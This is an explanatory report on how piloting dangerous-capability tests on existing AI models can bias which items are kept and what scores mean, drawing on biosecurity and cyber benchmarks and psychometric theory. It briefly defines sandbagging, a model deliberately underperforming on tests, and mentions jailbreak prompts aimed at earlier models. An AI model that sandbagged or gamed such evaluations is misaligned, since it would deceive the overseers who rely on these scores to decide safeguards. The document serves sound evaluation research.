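# Selection bias from piloting dangerous-capability tests on the models they will grade

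## What is a dangerous-capability test, and what does piloting it on models involve?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI developers and outside evaluators run these tests on new models, mostly before release. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and whether its developer should release it. Test builders often pilot their questions by trying them on existing models first, and they may keep or drop a question depending on how those models did. Piloting is sensible because it weeds out questions that are too easy or broken, but it also means that earlier models' results affect which questions later models are tested on.

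### What the tests look like and who runs them

Many of these tests resemble a written exam. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, with a focus on troubleshooting failed experiments. Such advice normally comes from an experienced colleague, and it would help someone grow a virus for a weapon as much as for a vaccine. In April 2026 SecureBio had a week to test two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer one scored 52.0%, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test, though specialists often answer only a subset of the questions.

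Some tests of hacking ability use a cyber range, which AISI (the UK government's AI Security Institute) describes as a simulated computer network, built by experts, that a model has to break into from start to finish. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result shows what they can do, not what an ordinary user would get from them. A range like this yields roughly one result per attempt, which leaves little to drop. Selection matters most for tests made of many separately scored questions.

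SecureBio, AISI and the private evaluator Irregular are all outside the companies whose models they test. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra on hacking challenges in four tiers, from Easy to Elite. Developers also run their own tests, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe a growing reliance on outside evaluators, who often get limited access and little time, in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator with a week of access can hardly rework a test for the model at hand, so the decisions its builders made about the questions months earlier still stand.

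### From a score to a decision

Most large AI developers have published a safety policy that ties test results to action. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, then assesses whether a new model has any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting promises "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, the developer takes a stated step. These steps include tighter security, limits on use and a halt to deployment plans, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by METR, an independent evaluator.

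OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can act on dangerous-capability test results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the "Critical" level needs such safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for hacking based on early results, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model was at that level and had delayed parts of its development and release. The evidence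 came from both automated tests and expert-led trials against a hardened browser and operating system, so a flaw in one test's score would have weakened part of the case, but probably not all of it.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. This description doesn't specify a test score, so somebody has to decide which score or result, on which test, counts as meeting it. That score or result is the test's *threshold*. A common reference point is the *expert baseline*, the score that human specialists get on the same questions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the companies' own thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified, at a time when the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require frameworks of this kind.

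### A test of ten questions

In an invented example, some virologists write ten questions about failed experiments. Each question is scored separately and is called an *item*, and the ten together are the *item pool*. Before publishing the items, the virologists pilot them, which means trying them out on four existing models, A, B, C and D. These four models are the *panel*. The *filter* is the rule for deciding which items to keep based on the panel's results, and the items kept are the *kept set*.

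On the full pool, A gets seven right, B six, C four and D three, an average of 50%. The table shows the detailed results and the outcome under each of three common filters.

| Items | Solved by | Drop what most models solve | Drop what no model solves | Keep what separates strong from weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A, B, C, D | drop | keep | drop |
| 3, 4 | A, B, C | drop | keep | keep |
| 5, 6 | A, B | keep | keep | keep |
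| 7 | A | keep | keep | keep |
| 8 | D | keep | keep | drop |
| 9, 10 | none | keep | drop | drop |
| Size of kept set | | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Panel's average on it | | 25% | 63% | 55% |

A language model picks its words partly at random, so model A, which solved item 7 during piloting, might fail it tomorrow. A *fresh run* is a new set of answers from a model, separate from those the filter used. For its own reports, SecureBio averages at least ten passes through the virology test to steady the score, but a filter that uses one pass per model has no averaging to reduce the effect of chance.

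### Three filters and the way each pushes difficulty

Builders drop solved items because an item that every model passes costs money to run and doesn't help compare them. Whole tests also become less useful as models improve. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes the co-founder of a security company whose AI agents passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that they barely distinguished the models. Builders usually decide which items to drop by counting how many models solve them. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of hard mathematical questions, accepted a question only if at most three of five chosen models answered it correctly. Li (2026)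 reports in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, dropped every question that more than half of eight models got right. Neither benchmark tests for dangerous capabilities, but the same kind of rule can be applied unchanged to tests that do.

This filter makes the test harder. In the example, it removes items 1 to 4, which lowers the panel's average from 50% to 25%. The remaining items are unchanged, but the mix of items now depends on these four models in particular.

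Dropping the items that no model solves has the opposite effect, raising the panel's average to 63%. Test builders do this because a question that every model fails may be hard, or its answer key may be wrong. Faulty questions are often to blame. Experts who re-marked six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traced 63% of the error cases they audited to faults in the benchmarks, such as wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions. But the filter also reduces the test's headroom, because the items it removes include those that a much stronger model would be the first to solve. That looks like the worst place to cut a test meant to warn of new abilities. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any Elite challenges, so a builder who had applied this filter with those two models as the panel would have deleted the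 entire tier.

The same Irregular results show why builders want trial data instead of relying on their own sense of what is hard. Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, so the human difficulty labels did not fully match how hard the challenges were for the model.

Many builders remove both the easiest and the hardest items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares fifteen candidate filters, including a family that keeps an item only if the panel's average pass rate on it falls within a set range. The widest range is 5% to 95% and the narrowest is 40% to 60%. Some narrow filters left too few items to estimate difficulty usefully. The effect of removing items from both ends on the overall pass rate depends on how many are removed from each. In the example, removing items 1 to 4 along with 9 and 10 leaves an average of 38%.

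The remaining filter keeps items that strong models solve and weak ones fail. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, gives this property the heaviest weight in its selection formula. It notes that the property differs from difficulty, since an item that every model fails is hard but does not distinguish between models. Another version of the filter drops any item on which success hardly correlates with a model's total score. In the example, the rule is that A and B together must do better on an item than C and D together. This removes item 8, which only the weakest model solved, and every item that all the models passed or all failed.

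This filter can make a test easier or harder, because it moves the test towards whatever level of difficulty splits the panel. Here the average score barely changes, from 50% to 55%, but the spread grows. The four models scored between 30% and 70% on the full pool, while on these five items A scores 100%, B 80%, C 40% and D 0%. A reader who saw only the kept items would think the models were much further apart than the pool suggests, and that A had mastered the subject.

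If a filter made the test harder or easier by the same amount for every model, the builders could measure the change and move the threshold to match. The change is a problem when it depends on which model is taking the test.

### Which model is being graded

A model that was on the panel is the most exposed to this bias. When the filter drops solved items, A's correct answers to items 3 and 4 lower its score. B and C also solved both items and D solved neither, so the items were removed because A was the third model to solve them. If A's place on the panel had gone to a model that failed those two items but otherwise answered as A did, the items would have stayed, and A would have scored five out of eight instead of three out of six. Li proves that under a filter of this kind a panel member's own answers can never raise its score, provided that the graded answers are the ones the filter used.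 If the model is run again for grading, the proof no longer applies, and the direction of the effect has to be measured.

OpenAI makes a similar allowance when testing whether models refuse unsafe requests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on prompts that attackers had developed to get past OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these prompts than Astra did, which the company says is expected given where the prompts came from.

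The next case is a successor in the same *model line*, a group of models that share a developer or a base model and descend from one another. A successor gave no answers during piloting, but it may have inherited its predecessor's strengths and weaknesses. If so, a kept set full of items the predecessor failed will be unusually hard for the successor too. An unrelated new model has no such tie, but it can be hard to tell how unrelated a model is, because developers train on overlapping material and do not always disclose what a model descends from. Li had to infer the lines from the models' names.

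The bias can also favor the panel. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese-language models, checks whether models used in building a test score too high on it. It compares a model used in its filtering with other models of the same family and with models from uninvolved families. The comparison does not settle much, because the families involved in the filtering included strong Claude and GPT models that might well have led under any filter. Still, the ten questions show how filtering can bias scores in either direction. Dropping solved items lowers A's score from 70% to 50%, while keeping the items that separate the models raises it to 100%.

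Two better-known problems can also distort a score. Contamination occurs when test items leak into a model's training data, so that a high score partly reflects memory. Concern about this led OpenAI to build a new set of 20 recently disclosed software flaws after Astra scored 100% on an existing exploit-writing test. Sandbagging occurs when a model deliberately scores below its real ability. A filter can distort a score even when no model has trained on the items and every model answers as well as it can.

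### The question in precise form

Suppose the virologists drop the solved items and publish items 5 to 10. Outside specialists average 60% on these six items, and the builders use that expert baseline as the threshold, which is intended to identify a model that troubleshoots as well as a virologist. A model needs four correct answers to cross the threshold, so Model A, with three, falls short.

A year later, evaluators grade two new models. A's successor solves everything A solved, plus item 9. A newcomer, N, solves items 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Both models solve four of the six kept items, which is enough to cross the threshold. On the original ten items, the successor would have scored eight and N seven, the same as A. N therefore scores higher than A on the kept items despite tying with it on the original ten, and ties with the successor on the kept items despite scoring lower on the original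 ten.

With six items, a single answer can produce gaps like these, and the pool is also an imperfect standard because some of its items may be broken. Real tests have hundreds of items, and the distortion could be too small to matter. The question is whether a later model's score on the kept set means what the builders intended, and whether this differs between models that were on the panel, their descendants, and unrelated models.

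## How far do current models decide which questions these tests keep?

The filters in the ten-question example matter in practice only if the people who build dangerous-capability tests use something like them. In the most detailed published accounts of how these tests were built, experts made most of the decisions about which items to keep, and there is little sign of the model-based rules that MMLU-Pro and similar benchmarks use. That may change, since in 2026 two research groups proposed cutting safety tests down to a small number of items chosen based on models' answers, and one of the groups tried this on a test of knowledge relevant to bioweapons.

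### How builders chose the items

WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and that at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team also removed questions that specialists flagged because they might reveal sensitive information. The paper's description of the dataset does not mention removing any question because of how a model performed on it.

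GPT-4, then a leading model, answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly, and two smaller open models answered 76.3% and 65.5%. MMLU-Pro drops any question that more than half the models on its panel answer correctly. With these three models as the panel, that rule would have removed at least three-fifths of the biology questions.

Li and colleagues held back 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private set and tested two models on them. Both models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, so this filter does not seem to have changed the difficulty much. Builders who filter by model scores could compare kept and dropped items in the same way, as long as they used models from outside the panel.

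WMDP also shrank after its first release, from 4,157 questions in an early version to 3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). According to update notes carried by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the project removed some security questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little dual-use potential. The notes credit people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for help with the biology removals. So two companies whose models take the test had some say in its contents, through their employees' judgement rather than their models' scores.

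The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) went through a much heavier cut. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) report keeping 1,010 of more than 7,000 candidate prompts, or about one in seven. The candidates came from web-based writing, people playing attackers, and existing benchmarks. The team removed duplicates, assessed whether each prompt could reveal "uplift", and applied general quality checks.

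Uplift here means how much a model outperforms another information tool, such as a search engine. How a team assesses uplift determines whether a model influences which prompts are kept. No AI model influences the choice if the team keeps a prompt because search engines handle it badly. But if the team keeps prompts because some model beat a search engine on them, it selects for that model's successes, and the model will look more dangerous on the kept set than it would on the full pool.

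The B3 team also piloted its benchmark on a model, but only after settling on the 1,010 items. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot in the third paper of the series, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They ran the full set through one open model, which they do not name because it refused so few dangerous requests. Fifteen experts then rated its answers for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. The pilot tested the grading procedure and exposed some problems, including a bug that made one rating tool skip items. It produced no expert baseline, because the experts did not answer the prompts themselves.

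The model's answers affected which results the experts saw. The team excluded refusals (about 8% of prompts) from the ratings, along with a few answers in which the model mistook the name of a bacterium for a vegetable. Every question stayed in the test, but the ratings cover only the answers that made sense. A model that produced more nonsense would have had more answers excluded without lowering its average rating.

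The record for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has less information about selection than WMDP's does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, but this doesn't rule out a model filter as well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used this test and two related ones in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of how much language models help beginners. Human specialists who had not seen the questions before had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.2% on the virology test, 31.0% on the one about human pathogens and 32.5% on the one about molecular biology.

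Evaluators sometimes also select questions from a finished test. Beam's developers used only the virology questions that need no images, 107 of the 279 they count in the full test. They give the experts' score on those same 107 questions, 21.1%. They were right to do so, because an expert baseline from one set of questions may not suit another. Here the experts' scores on the subset and the full test happen to be close.

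LAB-Bench is a collection of multiple-choice tests of practical biology research, and its ProtocolQA part covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Unlike the virology test, it is public, and a few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found some of its questions online. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained one of the company's open models to be as dangerous as possible. They tested it on ProtocolQA and used another part of LAB-Bench to train it. *K-Bench* (2026) mentions a 2026 successor, LABBench2, which asks for free responses in more realistic settings. A new edition like this lets builders decide again which old questions to keep.

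For hacking, Wallace and colleagues took their challenges from public competitions for people and sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. They trained the model on the two easier levels and some uncategorised challenges, and held back the professional ones for the final test. They had no human baseline, but expected that a security professional could solve most of the challenges. They also used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, to decide when to stop training. This meant using test items to select the model rather than using a model to select test items, so the resulting model's Cybench score would probably be somewhat inflated.

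Models can also help write the items. For *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can design biological mutations, language models drafted scenarios from biosecurity reports and human-written templates. The builders kept the scenarios that had matching laboratory data, and experts checked that these were feasible and reliable. A model that writes items may influence their content, but which scenarios met the data requirement depended on what laboratories had measured.

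| Test | Where the items came from | Recorded checks and filters | What human experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Academics and consultants | Expert checks, sensitivity, later length and relevance | Wrote and checked items |
| B3 | Web-based writing, simulated attackers, older benchmarks | Duplicates, uplift, quality | Rated one model's answers |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists | Review by virologists | Wrote, reviewed and answered items |
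| OpenAI's hacking challenges | Human competitions | Sorting by human level | No measured baseline |
| DRYLAB-Bench | Language models, with human templates | Matching laboratory data, expert validation | Checked items |

None of the steps in the table involves counting how many models solved an item. WMDP is the only test for which we can firmly conclude that no such count took place, because its scores at release would have been very different otherwise. The evidence for the other tests is weaker, and a phrase like "quality control" could refer to a model filter. It would still be wrong to assume that dangerous-capability tests follow the same rules as MMLU-Pro just because both consist of separately scored questions.

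### Why builders try items on models

WMDP also illustrates the drawback of leaving models out of question selection. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on its biology questions in 2024, leaving later models less than 20 percentage points to gain. Builders who want a test to last so look for questions that current models fail. Models still had plenty of room to improve at debugging laboratory protocols in 2025. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that their model trailed experts by more on this skill than on any other biological skill they measured.

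Another reason to drop questions after a pilot is to save experts' time. At 15 to 30 minutes per question, one specialist would need between 80 and 161 hours to answer all 322 questions in the original virology test. B3 needs experts to rate every model's answers because its prompts are open-ended and have no answer key. In the pilot, each of the fifteen experts had roughly 200 to 400 answers to rate. If a cheap trial run shows that some items give evaluators no useful information, dropping them saves specialists' time in the current round and with each new model.

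Trial runs also expose faults that authors overlook. The WMDP team had to fix formatting and character-encoding errors after releasing the test, and a careful pilot might have caught these. A subtler fault in multiple-choice questions is that a model may be able to pick the right option from the wording of the choices without knowing any biology. A virologist who already knows the answer will find this shortcut hard to notice, but models often take it, so a trial run can reveal it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous material from training data, uses WMDP's biology questions in a format that prevents the model from comparing the possible answers.

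Of these reasons, only the wish for headroom requires choosing items by how well models do on them. A builder who finds an encoding error can repair the item and keep it, whatever the models scored. Saving expert time does require dropping items, but the builder could drop them at random.

### Piloting on people, or on models that will not be graded

People can do some of the work of choosing questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten beginners without a scientific background answered questions using either language models or internet searches alone. With searches alone, they averaged 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the human-pathogen test, compared with 22.2% and 31.0% for specialists. So these tests separate specialists from beginners, and a builder can establish this without running any models. The builder could go further and keep the questions that specialists tend to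 solve and beginners tend to fail. This would resemble the filter that keeps questions separating strong models from weak ones, but it would tie the test to human expertise, which an expert baseline is meant to represent.

If the builder uses the same specialists' answers to choose items and to set the expert baseline, the baseline will be too high, because the filter favors items those specialists happened to get right. The builder would need a separate group for each task, and specialists are already scarce. Human difficulty is also an uncertain guide to difficulty for models, as GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's challenges showed.

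Test builders can also take their items from work that people have already done. OpenAI's hacking challenges came with difficulty levels from human contests. *K-Bench* describes BenchBench-Protocol, a test from the software company Benchling whose items come from edits that scientists made to published laboratory protocols. The mix of tasks therefore reflects scientific practice. But such items often lack a single correct answer, which makes them harder to grade.

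Piloting on a model that nobody will grade is cheaper than recruiting specialists. It works well for finding encoding errors, confusing instructions and faulty grading software, as B3's pilot did, but less well for judging headroom. A weak model's results cannot show how hard an item will be for a leading model, and a strong model probably resembles the ones that evaluators will grade. The B3 team chose its open model partly because its benchmark results were comparable to those of leading closed models. That made the trial realistic, but it would also have made the model a poor neutral filter if the team had used it to select items.

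### Short tests built from models' answers

Two studies from 2026 would give models much more influence over which questions are kept: Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, and Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Item response theory is a set of statistical models from human testing that use many test-takers' answers to estimate how hard each item is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Making these estimates from trial answers is called *item calibration*. An evaluator can then build a short fixed test from the most informative items, or an adaptive test that picks each item based on the model's answers so far.

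Spagliardi and colleagues used answers from 29 models to calibrate six safety benchmarks, including the biology part of WMDP, now reduced to 1,273 items. A small number of its items accounted for most of the separation between models, and the imbalance was greater than in the other five benchmarks. This is roughly what one would expect from a test whose builders never selected items for how well they separate models. The researchers first dropped items on which the models' answers hardly varied. With the number of models they had, their cut-off removed only items on which every model agreed, because a single dissenting model was enough to keep an item. This mild rule still removes any item that no current model can solve.

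They then measured how well a short test could reproduce the full test's ranking of ten models that had not been used to choose the items. The table gives the results for the biology part of WMDP. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| How the items were chosen | 78 items | 234 items |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptively, for each model | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Fixed set with the most total information | 0.85 | 0.92 |
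| Fixed set, informative items spread across difficulty levels | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| At random | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The fixed sets do not perform meaningfully better than a random draw. The adaptive test has a small lead at 78 items, which almost disappears at 234. For this benchmark, an evaluator who wanted a cheaper fixed test could therefore pick 78 items at random. That would save just as much money, and the choice would not depend on the 19 models used for calibration.

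The method did far better on AIR-Bench 2024, which tests how models respond to unsafe requests. Six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 reached an agreement of 0.91, while six random items reached 0.73. Savings of that size will tempt anyone who pays human graders or has only a week of access to a model.

Rivera and colleagues used 192 models and eight benchmarks. The benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, not dangerous capabilities, so any lesson for dangerous-capability tests is an inference. They found three underlying traits and built a fixed 25-item test for each. The test for strictness in refusing requests had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For the trait they label contextual harm, the improvement was negligible, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.067 for random items. They recommend that leading AI companies and evaluators adopt the approach.

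One of their checks shows how much the "most informative" items can depend on the panel of models. They split the models into two halves, calibrated the items on each half separately, and took the 25 items that best separated the models in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated separating power on one benchmark and 38% on another. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average raised these figures to 68% and 76%, which still left a loss of about a quarter to a third.

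Ranking models correctly is also not enough to apply a threshold, because a short test can put ten models in the right order while all ten score higher or lower than they would on the full test. Rivera and colleagues deal with this by fitting a curve that converts short-test scores into full-test scores. They fit the curve on the calibration models, so a threshold that relied on it would also depend on those models.

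This matters more for a capability test than for a comparison of today's models. An item is most informative about models that have roughly even odds of solving it, so a test made of such items will be matched in difficulty to the models used for calibration. A much stronger successor would solve most of them, and the evaluator would learn little about how far it had advanced. Spreading the items across difficulty levels should help, and in the table above it doesn't noticeably reduce agreement.

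Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their estimates depend on the models they evaluated and are not fixed properties of the items. Rivera and colleagues say that a short test's success does not show that its items will stay informative for future models. In both studies, the held-out models were a random selection from the same collection as the calibration models. In the larger study, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba's Qwen line, so a held-out Qwen model would almost always have had closely related models among those used to choose the items. Calibrating on older models and testing on newer ones from other developers would be harder and closer to how evaluators use a dangerous-capability test.

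## What does the theory of human testing say about choosing items from trial results?

The two short-test proposals from 2026 use statistical methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities. Psychometricians have long chosen exam questions by trying them out on people. They know the conditions under which an item's estimated difficulty does not depend on who took the trial, and that items chosen for good trial results tend to look better than they are. Their studies used people or simulated people, so applying the findings to dangerous-capability tests is an inference. The conditions for a stable difficulty estimate mostly do not hold for panels of AI models, and the tendency of chosen items to look better than they are is a greater concern with these panels than with people.

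### From trial answers to a difficulty estimate

Item calibration starts with a trial. Suppose test builders give a set of items to 600 students and mark each answer right or wrong. If 360 students solve an item, its pass rate is 60%.

The builders also measure the item's *discrimination*, or how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. They can rank the students by total score on the other items and compare how often the top and bottom thirds solve this one. If 85% of the top 200 solve the item and 35% of the bottom 200 do, the gap is 50 percentage points. A gap near zero suggests the item measures something other than the rest of the test, and a negative gap often points to a wrong answer key.

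Both numbers would change if the builders ran the trial on a different group. Item response theory tries to separate the item from the group by describing each item with a curve, which gives the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. In the two-parameter model, the curve is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, usually on a scale where the trial group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of solving it. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. exp(x) is e raised to the power x.

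A test-taker of average ability (θ = 0) solves an item with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.75)), or 32%. A strong test-taker (θ = 2) solves it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.25)), or 90%. An equally difficult item with a = 0.5 would separate the two much less, with probabilities of 44% and 68%.

Nobody knows the abilities in advance, so software estimates them together with the item parameters by finding the values that best fit the recorded answers. For multiple-choice tests, test builders often add a third parameter, c, for the chance that a very weak test-taker guesses correctly.

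The curve also shows how much an item contributes to measuring someone's ability. In the two-parameter model, this *information* equals a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the person's chance of solving it. Information is highest when P is 0.5. The test's total information is the sum across its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that total. Because the formula squares a, overestimating an item's discrimination by 20% inflates its information by 44% where P is 0.5.

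### When the estimate does not depend on the trial group

An item's pass rate changes with the group that takes it, but its a and b can stay the same. Suppose everyone in one trial group has ability 0 and everyone in another has ability 2. Their pass rates on the first item above are 32% and 90%, so the natural logarithms of their odds of success are −0.75 and 2.25. Plotted against ability, these log-odds lie on a straight line that has a slope of 1.5 and crosses zero at 0.5, which gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. Groups with abilities −1 and 1 would have pass rates of 10% and 68%, and the same calculation would yield the same a and b.

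If this property held for AI models, filtering would cause much less trouble. Suppose half the items in a pool have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 2, all with a = 1. A test-taker with ability 1 scores 50% on the pool, and one with ability 3 scores 84%. If the builders drop the easy half, the scores fall to 27% and 73%. The first score falls by 23 points and the second by 11, so no single correction to the percentages would work for both. But builders who know the item parameters can still convert either percentage into the right ability. A threshold set at ability 1, unlike one set at 50% correct, would therefore mean the same on both versions of the test.

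The conversion works only if the model fits. A single ability must account for the pattern of answers, and once that ability is known, success on one item must not help predict success on another. A virology test could violate this if some items tested knowledge of published papers and others tested reading gel images, because two test-takers could then have the same total score but different strengths. The three traits that Rivera and colleagues found suggest that a single ability is not enough to explain answers on safety benchmarks either.

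The trial group must also cover the abilities that the test will later measure. *The Test Development Process*, a set of university course slides, describes a simulation of 1,000 people in which two related measures have a correlation of 0.48. Among only those who score more than about one standard deviation above average on one measure, the correlation is 0.29. Likewise, a trial on a narrow group of test-takers can make a useful item look as if it barely discriminates. If everybody in the trial fails an item, its difficulty could be any large number, so the software's estimate depends on the builders' prior assumptions.

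Finally, an item has to be equally hard for equally able people in different groups. If it isn't, it has *differential item functioning*. For example, a mathematics question about cricket scores may be harder for students who have never seen the game than for classmates who have and are just as good at mathematics. Psychometricians find such items by matching people from the two groups on total score and comparing pass rates within each matched band. They match on score because one group may have a higher overall pass rate just by being better at the subject.

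The ten-question example contains such a pattern. Model A and the newcomer N both solve seven items, but only A solves items 4 and 7, and only N solves items 8 and 9. With only one model on each side, we can't tell whether these items favor one model's training over the other's or the models were lucky on different questions.

Even when all these conditions hold, two trials put difficulty and ability on different scales, because each trial sets its own average ability to zero. Builders connect the scales with *anchor items*, which appear in both versions of a test. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.4 in the first trial and −0.6 in the second. If the spread of ability is the same in both groups, the second group must be one unit more able on average, so the builders add 1 to every difficulty and ability from the second trial.

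This calculation depends heavily on the anchors. If they had leaked into the second group's study material and so seemed half a unit easier, their average difficulty would come out at −1.1. The builders would then add 1.5 instead of 1, and everyone in the second group would appear half a unit more able than they are. Contaminated anchors could cause the same error with AI models.

### Capitalization on chance

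An item's trial result depends partly on luck. Some items look more discriminating than they are because a few strong test-takers guessed right and a few weak ones made careless mistakes. Builders who keep the items with the best results therefore keep a disproportionate number of these lucky items. If they then cite the same trial as evidence of the test's quality, they overstate that quality. Psychometricians call this *capitalization on chance*.

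The classic demonstration is a short 1950 paper by the psychometrician Edward Cureton. He considered researchers who use the same data both to choose items that predict an outcome and to measure how well those items predict it. He called the resulting figures "Baloney", as Vul and Pashler (2012) report in *Voodoo and circularity errors*.

Random answers are enough to produce the effect. Suppose 30 students answer 200 items by tossing a coin, and a researcher keeps the 20 items that correlate best with the students' school grades. The correlations across all 200 items will have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the best 20 will average about 0.33. The students' total scores on those 20 items will correlate with their grades at roughly 0.8, because the chance correlations add up while the rest of the noise partly cancels out. If a new class also answers by tossing a coin, the expected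 correlation is zero.

Vul and Pashler found the same error in brain imaging. More than half of the correlations they surveyed between brain activity and social behaviour came from brain regions that researchers had picked because the correlation there was high. *A longstanding principle in statistics* (Gelman, 2009) includes a letter in which Pashler remarks that psychometricians confronted this problem long before machine learning. The imaging work also showed that a higher cut-off admits fewer useless regions but makes the overestimate larger for those it admits, because a result needs more luck to clear it.

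Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, review how psychometricians studied the effect using item response theory. In papers from 1993 and 1994, Hambleton, Jones and a co-author found that builders who favor items with high estimated discrimination are likely to overstate the test's information. The overstatement was worse with smaller trial groups (400 people in their case) and when builders picked a few items from a large pool.

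Van der Linden and Glas extended this work to adaptive tests in 2000. They started from 100 items in an English test for Dutch schools and varied the number of people used to calibrate them. Items calibrated on smaller groups were selected more often, especially those calibrated on only 250 people, presumably because estimates from smaller groups contain more large overestimates. The pattern persisted in tests of 40 items and under several selection rules. A standard method of limiting how often each item appears helped only partly.

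*Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, a later chapter by van der Linden and Glas, treats adaptive testing as one case of picking the best subset from a larger set of variables. They argue that any such selection is likely to favor variables that look good partly because of estimation error. Filtering an item pool by models' results is also a selection of this kind, so their argument applies to it, although they were not writing about AI models.

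Olea and colleagues measured the size of the effect in simulations based on an online test of English grammar. They generated pools of 197 and 788 items and calibrated them on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people. They then gave tests of 20 to 40 items to new simulated people, 1,000 at each of nine ability levels. Some tests were adaptive, and others used randomly chosen items. Because the researchers knew the items' true parameters, they could compare the information each test appeared to provide with what it actually provided.

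With 1,000 people in the calibration, the information estimates for the adaptive tests were about 12% to 24% too high over a broad range of abilities. With 500 people, they were about 30% too high, and close to 40% at one ability level. In the large pool, at some middling abilities, more than nine in ten of the items the computer chose had overestimated discrimination, compared with about half of randomly drawn items, which is what one would expect without selection.

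Overstating the information by 40% makes the reported standard error of a single score about 15% too small, because the standard error varies inversely with the square root of the information. An error of that size can change a verdict. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and an evaluator estimates a model's ability at 1.0, with a reported standard error of 0.30. The 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 1.59, so the model appears to be clearly above the threshold. The correct standard error is about 0.355, which widens the interval to between 0.30 and 1.70, and the threshold falls inside it.

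The ability estimates had little systematic error in the adaptive tests, and over the middle range of abilities they were about as accurate with 500 calibration subjects as with 1,000. So in this setting, choosing items by their trial results made the builders too confident in the scores, but it did not make people look more or less able than they were.

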